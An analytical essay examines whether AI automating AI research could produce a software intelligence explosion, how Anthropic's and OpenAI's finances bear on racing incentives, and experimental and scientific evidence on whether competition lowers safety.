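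The data on chess software are good because programs' playing strength has been on record for decades. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated in 2024 that $r$ was 0.83 for chess programs, according to Tadepalli. At that value, cumulative research has to grow 2.3-fold for efficiency to double, so progress would slow even if AI did all the research.

### Estimating r from past progress

When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every nine months and effort doubles every twelve, $r$ is about 1.3.

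Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated $r$ for three fields of AI. They measured efficiency using existing estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given performance has fallen, and measured effort by counting the papers published in each field each year.

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
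| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | About 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. For example, language models use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind these models. If effort outside the field grew more slowly than effort inside it, the true $r$ is higher. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

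Chan and colleagues calculate from these estimates that the pace of research would increase tenfold about 17 months after full automation if $r$ stayed the same and nothing else slowed progress. But the calculation uses an average $\lambda$ of 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers would raise the pace by 164 percent. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and hope that the ratio $r$ is more reliable than its parts. With the same $r$ and a $\lambda$ of 0.6, the tenfold increase would take about three years.

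### Separating software from compute

The biggest weakness of these estimates is that labs' compute grew rapidly over the same years. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips for experiments, and an explosion driven by software alone would not have that growth in compute.

Ho and Whitfill tried to allow for this with data on OpenAI since late 2022. Each year, its staff grew about 2.3-fold and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language models improved about threefold. Compute took roughly two thirds of the research budget, so they gave it two thirds of the weight in their measure of research effort. These figures imply an $r$ of about 0.96.

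That figure still assumes that staff and compute grow together. If chips are fixed and labor has a third of the weight, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26 percent. Dividing every estimate of $r$ by three to account for this lowers the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42. After this adjustment, none of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates supports a software intelligence explosion.

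Some software improvements are also worthwhile only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which helps a lot when training compute is high and relatively little when it is low. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli reports that scale-dependent changes contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else.

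The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, such as better ways of using tools.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli estimates one $r$ for capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) and another for efficiency (how much research it produces per unit of compute). Both must exceed 1 for an explosion.

Tadepalli divides the yearly improvement in efficiency by the growth of research staff at leading labs, which is about 2.4-fold a year. Four sources give very different rates of improvement.

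| What the source measures | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open-weight models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

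The cost of running models matters most because it determines how many AI researchers a lab's chips can support. Tadepalli therefore gives the first source half the weight and each of the others a sixth, which produces an overall estimate of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate would be 0.92 with equal weights and 1.26 without the last source, so a defensible change in the weights can move the central estimate across the threshold.

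The capability estimate starts from METR's finding that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to more training compute. If research hours are spread across long tasks as in METR's test set, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. Software progress alone would then shrink the human-only share by about 69 percent a year.

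Shrinking the human-only share raises the limit that human work places on research. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how well research tasks substitute for each other, halving it raises the limit nearly sixfold. The resulting $r$ for capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

This estimate has more room for error. If research tasks couldn't substitute for each other at all, $r$ would fall to about 1.35. The conversion from horizons to work depends on the 15 tasks in the sample that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli fits the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only 30 percent of the remaining work, and $r$ falls to about 1.4. Under both pessimistic assumptions, it falls to about 0.5. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research.

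Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that drew each input from its plausible range. Capability passed its threshold in 85 percent of them, efficiency in 56 percent, and both in 49 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth by efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 percent. Labs could therefore resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how quickly the cost of running their models at a fixed level of performance is falling.

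The model leaves out the compute labs need for experiments. Adjusting for that compute as Ho and Whitfill do would put Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency well below 1. The model also leaves out AI that is better than any person at choosing what research to pursue, which could make an explosion more likely.

### Limits from experiments, data and time

The adjustment for fixed compute depends on how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, progress can continue on labor alone, but if it is below 1, fixed compute eventually caps the pace of research, however many researchers there are.

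Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity in two ways in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with contradictory results. Tadepalli reports that the estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research compute, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they counted only experiments near the scale of the largest models. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers can't replace any experiments.

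Which answer is right depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in a large model. Suppose a lab has enough compute for 100 experiments a year, each a hundredth the size of its main training run, and better methods then make all training three times as efficient. If experiments at the old scale are still informative, the lab can run 300 a year. If they have to grow in proportion to the main model, which has also become three times as powerful, the lab can still run only 100.

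Chan and colleagues consider this unresolved. Labs can already use scaling laws to extrapolate prediction error from very small models, and automated researchers might find better ways to extrapolate. But some methods that work in small models may fail in large ones. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly by randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover.

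Labs treat compute as scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August the company restricted where researchers could run its Astra model. Within a week, the computing capacity devoted to practice runs for Astra-class models fell 59 percent. Researchers ran other models instead, which made up about 85 percent of the loss.

Even if compute limits the pace of software progress, that limit can still be high. Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that with an elasticity of about 0.83, unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold with today's compute. With an elasticity of about 0.71, the same formula gives a limit of about sixfold, so a year's progress would take about two months.

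A shortage of data could also hold research back. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Reinforcement learning eases this limit where a computer can check the answers. AI research partly meets that condition, since an agent can change a training method and measure whether the result improves. Fields such as biology may need slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

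Nobody has direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow an intelligence explosion. Labs could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement this can produce.

### How much research AI already does

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish figures on automation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

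Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 378 detailed categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Its model Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated that kind of task was. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but no category ran entirely without people. The main weakness is that Anthropic's own model did the rating.

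By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less in total than people did. But in the six months to mid-August, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning.

### Why automation doesn't translate directly into speed

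Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work, and AI does 26 hours' worth instantly. People still have to do the other 74 hours, so the project goes 1.35 times as fast. If labor has a third of the weight in research and compute doesn't change, research effort rises by 11 percent. At 90 percent automation, under the same assumptions, labor rises tenfold but research effort rises only 2.2-fold.

The 26 percent figure can also understate the effect, because AI speeds up much of the work that people still lead. The share of code that AI writes overstates it. AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, but agents make it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code.

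It is also unclear how much faster a lab advances when its staff become more productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of progress would require a roughly 40-fold productivity gain. Redwood guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough. If the pace is proportional to a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain would make progress 1.3 times as fast under Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast under Redwood's.

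Measuring the pace of progress directly avoids this problem. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

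Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI. By that guess, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

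This is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't establish that $r$ is above 1. Anthropic's compute was still growing, and AI was taking over new tasks quickly. Both can raise the pace for a while, even if research would slow down once the number of chips stopped growing and the remaining tasks were hard to automate. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but $r$ describes the long run.

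### What research could do even if the acceleration fades

Chan and colleagues conclude that a software intelligence explosion is consistent with the existing evidence. They think productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to start one, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They find the evidence on diminishing returns limited but favorable to an explosion, and the evidence on compute mixed. Their assessment carries some weight because its authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, as well as the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

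They also estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI's chips could support the equivalent of about 20 million of them. The estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens OpenAI can generate each day by the roughly 500,000 tokens an AI agent uses on a day's worth of research. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

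A workforce that large could matter a lot even if progress didn't sustain itself. Suppose a lab with 2,000 researchers automates all its research at once and gains the equivalent of 20 million. Suppose also that labor has a third of the weight in research, $\lambda$ is 0.6, and $r$ is 1.26 before the adjustment for fixed compute and 0.42 after it. The ten-thousandfold increase in labor makes research only about six times as fast at first, and the pace then falls as ideas get harder to find. Even so, if efficiency had been improving threefold a year, it would improve about 48-fold in the first year after automation.

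This example almost certainly exaggerates the speed, since labs are automating gradually and 20 million researchers would get in each other's way more than the equation allows. But it shows how a temporary acceleration could affect the race between labs. If an equally efficient rival automated three months later, the first lab would by then be about three times as efficient as the rival. By the end of the year, it would be only 1.7 times as efficient. The first lab would therefore have the most to gain from its lead in the first few months, when it would also have had the least time to check what its automated researchers were building.

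## Evidence on revenue, profit and who keeps the gains

Company accounts are the most direct evidence of whether spending on capability pays. Anthropic published its accounts for the first time on October 26, 2026, in the S-1 filing for its share sale, and added third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports of what it tells investors.

### Anthropic's revenue and compute costs

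Between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about thirtyfold, while its spending on compute grew about sixfold. The table combines figures from Michael Parekh's *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (2026), Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), and Quartz (2026).

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
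|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $0.4 billion | $2.51 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.1 billion | About $1.50 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $0.71 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $0.48 |

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research on future models. In the third quarter, revenue rose 47 percent to $17 billion, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million.

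*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave investors two main reasons for the loss. It spent $5 billion on compute rented at short notice, which costs "significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. If short-term compute cost 13 percent more than long-term compute, the extra cost was as large as the loss.

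This loss reduced profitability. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charge, fell from 19 to 15 percent. But the loss doesn't mean that compute had become unprofitable, since a company that pays extra for chips presumably expects them to earn more than they cost.

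Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but this is a poor measure of how its business performed. About $72.4 billion of the loss came from notes that investors can convert into shares. When the company's estimated value rose, accounting rules required it to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss, although no money left the company. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash over the same six months, after using $1.5 billion in the same period a year earlier.

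### OpenAI's revenue and losses

OpenAI's revenue grew nearly 50 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion. Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

That ratio makes OpenAI look closer to profit than it is. Revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, so each additional dollar of revenue came with $1.24 of additional cost. If that pattern continued, the loss per dollar of revenue would fall toward 24 cents rather than zero, and the total loss would keep growing. The adjusted loss also leaves out $2.6 billion in stock-based pay.

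OpenAI's growth then seems to have slowed sharply. Its annualized revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) was about $50 billion at the end of September and still about $50 billion at the end of November, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI, however, says it is growing rapidly. At $50 billion a year, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $12.5 billion, 25 percent more than in the third quarter.

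Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales that cloud companies make on its behalf and OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of cost, while OpenAI may record $80 of revenue, but the profit is the same either way.

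How a company counts partners' sales can make a large difference to its reported revenue. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that OpenAI reported annualized revenue in October that was $20 billion below what it had told investors a month earlier. Axios reported that the earlier figure, $70 billion, had counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. If the same adjustment applied to the whole third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would have been about $14 billion, much closer to Anthropic's $17 billion, but its loss would have been the same.

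### Profit per model and profit per company

A lab can earn back the cost of every model and still lose money every year. For example, this would happen if a lab developed each model in one year and sold it in the next, and each model earned twice its development cost after serving costs but cost four times as much to develop as the one before.

| Year | Income from last year's model | Spending on the next model | Company's profit |
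|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $4 billion | −$2 billion |
| 3 | $8 billion | $16 billion | −$8 billion |
| 4 | $32 billion | $64 billion | −$32 billion |

The first three models cost $21 billion and earned $42 billion, yet the company lost more each year. It will keep losing money as long as its development spending grows each year by a larger multiple than each model earns on its cost. If it had spent only $16 billion in year 4, it would have made a $16 billion profit that year.

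This makes a growing lab's losses hard to interpret. It also makes the lab fragile, because most of its spending is always on a model that it has not started selling. If the $64 billion model earns only $16 billion, the lab will have lost $27 billion overall, even though each of its first three models earned twice what it cost.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough version of this calculation. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Revenue from existing models therefore exceeded the cost of serving them by $13.9 billion. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research on future models. This figure probably includes salaries and other research costs, because Anthropic spent only about $8.9 billion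 on all compute in those months.

The $13.9 billion exceeds Anthropic's total operating costs in 2025, which were roughly $13 billion. On that comparison, the 2025 spending paid for itself within six months. This somewhat overstates the return, because research and sales work in early 2026 also contributed to the revenue. The comparison also measures only the average return at one successful lab. Calculating the marginal return would require knowing how much revenue Anthropic would have lost if it had spent, say, half as much, and nobody outside the company knows that.

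Separating the costs of current and future models can also make a lab look more profitable than it is. Without any research costs, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $9 billion in the first half of 2026. But Zhang and colleagues' sales data showed that customers quickly leave for newer models, so a lab that stopped developing them might soon lose much of its current business. Part of what a lab spends on its next model is therefore a cost of keeping its existing customers.

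OpenAI may be losing money because it is developing a much larger successor to its current models, because those models don't earn enough, or both. The figures it has given investors, as reporters describe them, don't separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research. OpenAI also serves many people who pay nothing, and it has only recently begun showing them ads.

### Spending committed in advance

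The four largest builders of data centers expect to spend $720 billion or more in 2026. That equals a little over 2 percent of US output, though some of the money will go abroad and some to ordinary cloud computing. British railway construction took a much larger share, about 7 percent of national output at its peak in 1847. But AI investors have far less time to earn their money back, because AI chips become outdated within several years, while railway lines stayed useful for generations. Many people who bought railway shares during the boom lost heavily, while passengers and shippers continued to benefit from the lines.

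Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. The total includes contracts it signed after September. Tully examined $630 billion of the contracts and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of them by value, so it owes $441 billion whether or not it uses the chips.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, so Anthropic had about $41 of commitments it couldn't cancel for each dollar its customers had committed.

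How much revenue Anthropic needs depends on how long the contracts run. If the $895 billion is spread evenly over ten years and compute keeps costing 48 cents per dollar of revenue, the company needs about $187 billion in revenue a year. Over twenty years, it needs about $93 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion at an annual rate. Some of the contracts last only five years, so payments will probably be larger in the early years. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, similarly concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

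At the third quarter's growth rate, Anthropic would reach $187 billion a year in about eight months. At 10 percent a quarter, it would take more than two and a half years. Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline. Williams thinks demand for products such as Claude Code may be close to saturation, in which case the company could struggle to pay.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Even if the company received all the money from the sale, the two sums would cover only about half of the $441 billion.

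Investors became more doubtful during the autumn. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, below the roughly $2 trillion investors had expected. Tangermann also describes growing concern about data center debt. OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027.

Even the lower valuation depends on enormous growth. If investors pay 20 times annual profit for a mature company, a value of $1.3 trillion requires $65 billion of profit a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's current revenue. A high share price reflects what investors hope capability will earn, so it isn't evidence that the spending has already paid off.

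### Who collects the money

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's most profitable so far, the company paid compute suppliers 48 cents of each dollar of revenue and kept about 8 cents as operating profit. The other 44 cents went to staff, marketing, the cloud companies that sell its models, and other costs.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors, sales channels and competitors, as 程 (2026) points out in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*. Google is the clearest example. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud and about $161 billion to leases of computer systems that use Google's chips, which it gets through the chipmaker Broadcom. Anthropic's strategic business partners also hold non-voting shares in the company.

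This reduces the prize gap for a company like Google. If Claude beats Google's models, Google loses some customers but still rents computers to Anthropic. As long as Anthropic can pay, Google's contracts work like the outside investments that made both labs careful in the two-lab example. A lab that earns money only from its own models doesn't have this protection.

Customers gain too, but company accounts don't show how much. The best sign is that they keep buying more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Total revenue had grown about twelvefold, so if both figures cover the same period, those customers would account for roughly three quarters of current revenue. They presumably expected the additional use to be worth more than it cost.

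Competition passes part of the gain to customers as lower prices. OpenAI made "aggressive price cuts" in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic estimated that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

That was only about 3 percent of what it would otherwise have earned. The price of a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, or 33 to 44 percent a quarter. Anthropic's average price can fall much more slowly because customers keep moving to better models, which sell for close to what the previous ones cost when new. A lab near the front can therefore avoid most of the fall in prices, but only while it keeps improving its models.

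Large customers can bargain for more of the gains. Two customers each provided 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. The filing doesn't name them, but according to 程, some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that also let users choose models from Anthropic's rivals. If so, either could move a lot of business to another lab without changing its own product much.

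Anthropic has probably become less dependent on them since. By the end of September 2026, it had more than 11,900 customers that each paid at least $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier, and about 250 of them paid more than $10 million. But it could still lose many customers at once if a competitor made them a better offer.

### Concentration without a settled winner

Korinek and Vipra expect economies of scale and scope to push the market for frontier models toward concentration. They worry that one supplier could come to dominate it, and that companies controlling chips, cloud computing or widely used software could extend their market power to AI models.

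The accounts already show strong economies of scale. Anthropic's research cost $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. A newcomer with a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would have to spend about $6 per dollar of revenue to match that research. Few investors could fund that for long, so the number of frontier labs will probably stay small.

But a few suppliers can still compete hard. Korinek and Vipra described intense competition in 2024, and the leading labs were still cutting prices two years later. This complicates the race argument. The cost of research keeps newcomers out, but existing labs can't relax because each has the money and staff to overtake the others.

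In the third quarter of 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic both grew by nearly half, so most of their growth must have come from new demand rather than from each other's customers. OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled, which would account for about $2.5 billion of its $3.3 billion increase in revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the same months, even though businesses are its main market too. Anthropic might still have grown faster without OpenAI's price cuts and new models.

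### How long a lead lasts

The leading company in AI capability, as measured by METR's time-horizon test, changed at least three times in under three years. OpenAI's GPT-4 set the record in 2023, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 held it in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 took it that August, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed it in November. PitchBook (2026), a financial research company, estimated in June that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to twelve months, but that switching costs keep customers for longer.

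Open-weight models are close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in December that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Both estimates compare test scores, and an open-weight model with the same scores as a closed one may do worse on a customer's own work.

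The open-weight lag limits how long a lab can charge a high price for a given ability, because after a few months other companies can host a comparable model and charge little more than the cost of running it. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in a quarter when such models were available. Many customers evidently pay a lot to have an ability three months earlier, or value other things the labs provide, such as reliability and support.

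OpenAI's early lead in revenue also proved temporary. OpenAI took in about $3.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as Anthropic. A year later, Anthropic reported 1.7 times as much revenue as OpenAI, or about 1.2 times after a rough adjustment for how each counts partners' sales. Being first with ChatGPT didn't protect OpenAI from a rival with better coding tools, but it may have given OpenAI a more lasting advantage with individual users, more than 100 million of whom pay for its products.

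Anthropic's lead may be temporary too. Its growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models were less impressive than its rivals', along with customers' complaints about how Anthropic retains data from its Fable model. Seasonal demand, lower prices and the larger base may also have contributed.

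Even so, Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half during what Mowshowitz calls a rough patch. Falling behind for a quarter slowed its growth, but it didn't lose enough existing customers to reduce total sales. This fits PitchBook's view that companies keep customers longer than they keep a lead in capability, but the evidence is weak because rapid growth in demand could have hidden many departures.

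Company valuations don't show how large the prize gap between first and second place is. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, close to Anthropic's $1.3 trillion. But two evenly matched labs would have similar valuations even if the eventual winner took everything, since each would have about the same chance of winning.

### Why a short lead still rewards speed

A lab can profit from having the best model even if its lead is short. Anthropic took in about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. If having the best model raised its sales by 10 percent, each month in the lead would bring in about $480 million more after serving costs. A lab about to take the lead would lose that much by spending another month on tests.

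A short lead can also keep more labs in the race than a permanent one. Unlike a follower with no hope of winning a patent race, a lab whose rival will be ahead for only a few months has no reason to quit. If it catches up a month sooner, it stops losing customers a month sooner, and it gets another chance to lead with its next model. Every release therefore rewards speed again, though by less than a permanent lead would.

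How much danger labs would accept for this reward depends heavily on whether any of the advantage remains after the lead ends. If the $480 million a month halves every nine months, it adds up to about $6 billion, only half a percent of what Anthropic is worth. In the two-lab example, with first place worth $1.3 trillion and second place $6 billion less, both labs would race only if each fast lab added less than about a 0.14 percent chance of catastrophe.

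If coming second permanently reduced a lab's value by 20 percent, both labs would race even if each fast lab added a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. The loss could be permanent if customers stay with the first lab and its revenue pays for more chips. The lasting part of the advantage therefore matters far more than the months of higher sales.

The lasting part of the gain from a capability lead looks limited so far. The lead has moved between labs within months, Anthropic overtook a rival that had far more revenue, and open-weight models follow closely. But customers seem slow to leave, and a lab that earns more can buy more of the compute that its next model needs. Two years of fast growth are too short a record to measure how much of the gain lasts. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models "increasingly perform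 our research." This could lead labs to expect future leads to last longer than past ones, and a lab that expects this will race harder than past leads would justify.

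## Evidence on whether competition lowers safety in practice

Company accounts don't record the precautions a lab skipped, so they can't show whether a close rival makes a lab less careful. Experiments let researchers watch people choose between speed and safety, and a race among biologists left objective records of the quality of their work. For AI labs, the best evidence is what they have written into their safety policies and what they did when they had something to lose by slowing down.

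### Experiments with a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reported on 338 people who played a simulated AI race in pairs. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

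The player in front won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. Unsafe choices paid a little more in each round but raised the chance that a winner would lose everything. A winner who had chosen unsafe every time faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of this, depending on the group, and one who had done so half the time faced half that chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected the maximum risk to affect how often people chose safe development, and they expected people's general attitudes to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent.

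The clearest other pattern was that people were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their rival had. The coefficient was 0.607, so the odds were about 1.8 times as high. Someone who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time would choose it about 65 percent of the time.

The result in the paper's title, about falling behind, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices. When a player had just chosen unsafe, being ahead didn't reduce unsafe play.

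The payoffs may help explain why the maximum risk had so little effect. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, list them in full. They imply these expected payoffs over nine rounds against a rival that always chooses safe:

| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
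| Always unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single unsafe choice turns a tie into a win and adds very little risk, so it substantially raises a player's expected winnings in all three groups. The game is also a poor match for the AI market because a player half a step ahead takes the whole prize, whereas labs that trail by a few months still sell billions of dollars' worth of AI.

The experiment has other limits as evidence about labs. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. Each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player's own winnings, so it doesn't test whether people disregard a danger that others share. Because the rival's moves weren't random, two players provoking each other over several rounds would also produce the same pattern as one player reacting to the other. Pairing people with a computer that chose at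 random would distinguish between these explanations.

Firms also differ from individuals playing for small sums. They have lawyers, boards and months to decide, and they can talk to each other. I expect a lab's leaders to be more attentive to the level of danger than these players were, though they could still react strongly to a rival's launch.

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the game in August 2026 with seven language models as the players. When first tested on their understanding of the game, models that could recite the rules often lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated expected payoffs, and relabeling the options could change what they did later. Models that chose unsafe development equally often could react quite differently to a rival's moves. In races with three to five players, adding competitors didn't steadily raise or lower the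 amount of unsafe play.

These results are weak evidence of how companies behave, since no lab lets a model set the pace of development. But they are a reason to distrust simulations that use language models in place of executives.

### A scientific race with measurable quality

Biologists who work out the structures of proteins also race to publish, because the first team gets most of the credit. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied them in *Race to the Bottom* (2025). Scientists deposit their structures in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which records when a team collected its data, when it submitted the finished structure, and several objective measures of the structure's quality.

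Hill and Stein used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how much attention its structure would get. Comparing crowded projects with uncrowded ones directly could mislead, since a project might attract few teams because it was difficult. Proteins with more of this predicted potential attracted more teams. Teams working on proteins at the 90th percentile of potential finished about two months sooner than teams at the 10th, and their structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If scores follow a bell curve, the average high-potential structure was worse than about three quarters of the low-potential ones.

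Important proteins might also be harder to study well. Hill and Stein checked this by looking at research consortia that were set up to deposit many structures and whose scientists depended less on publishing first. These groups also worked on high-potential proteins, but the drop in quality was much smaller. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the race rather than from the difficulty of studying these proteins.

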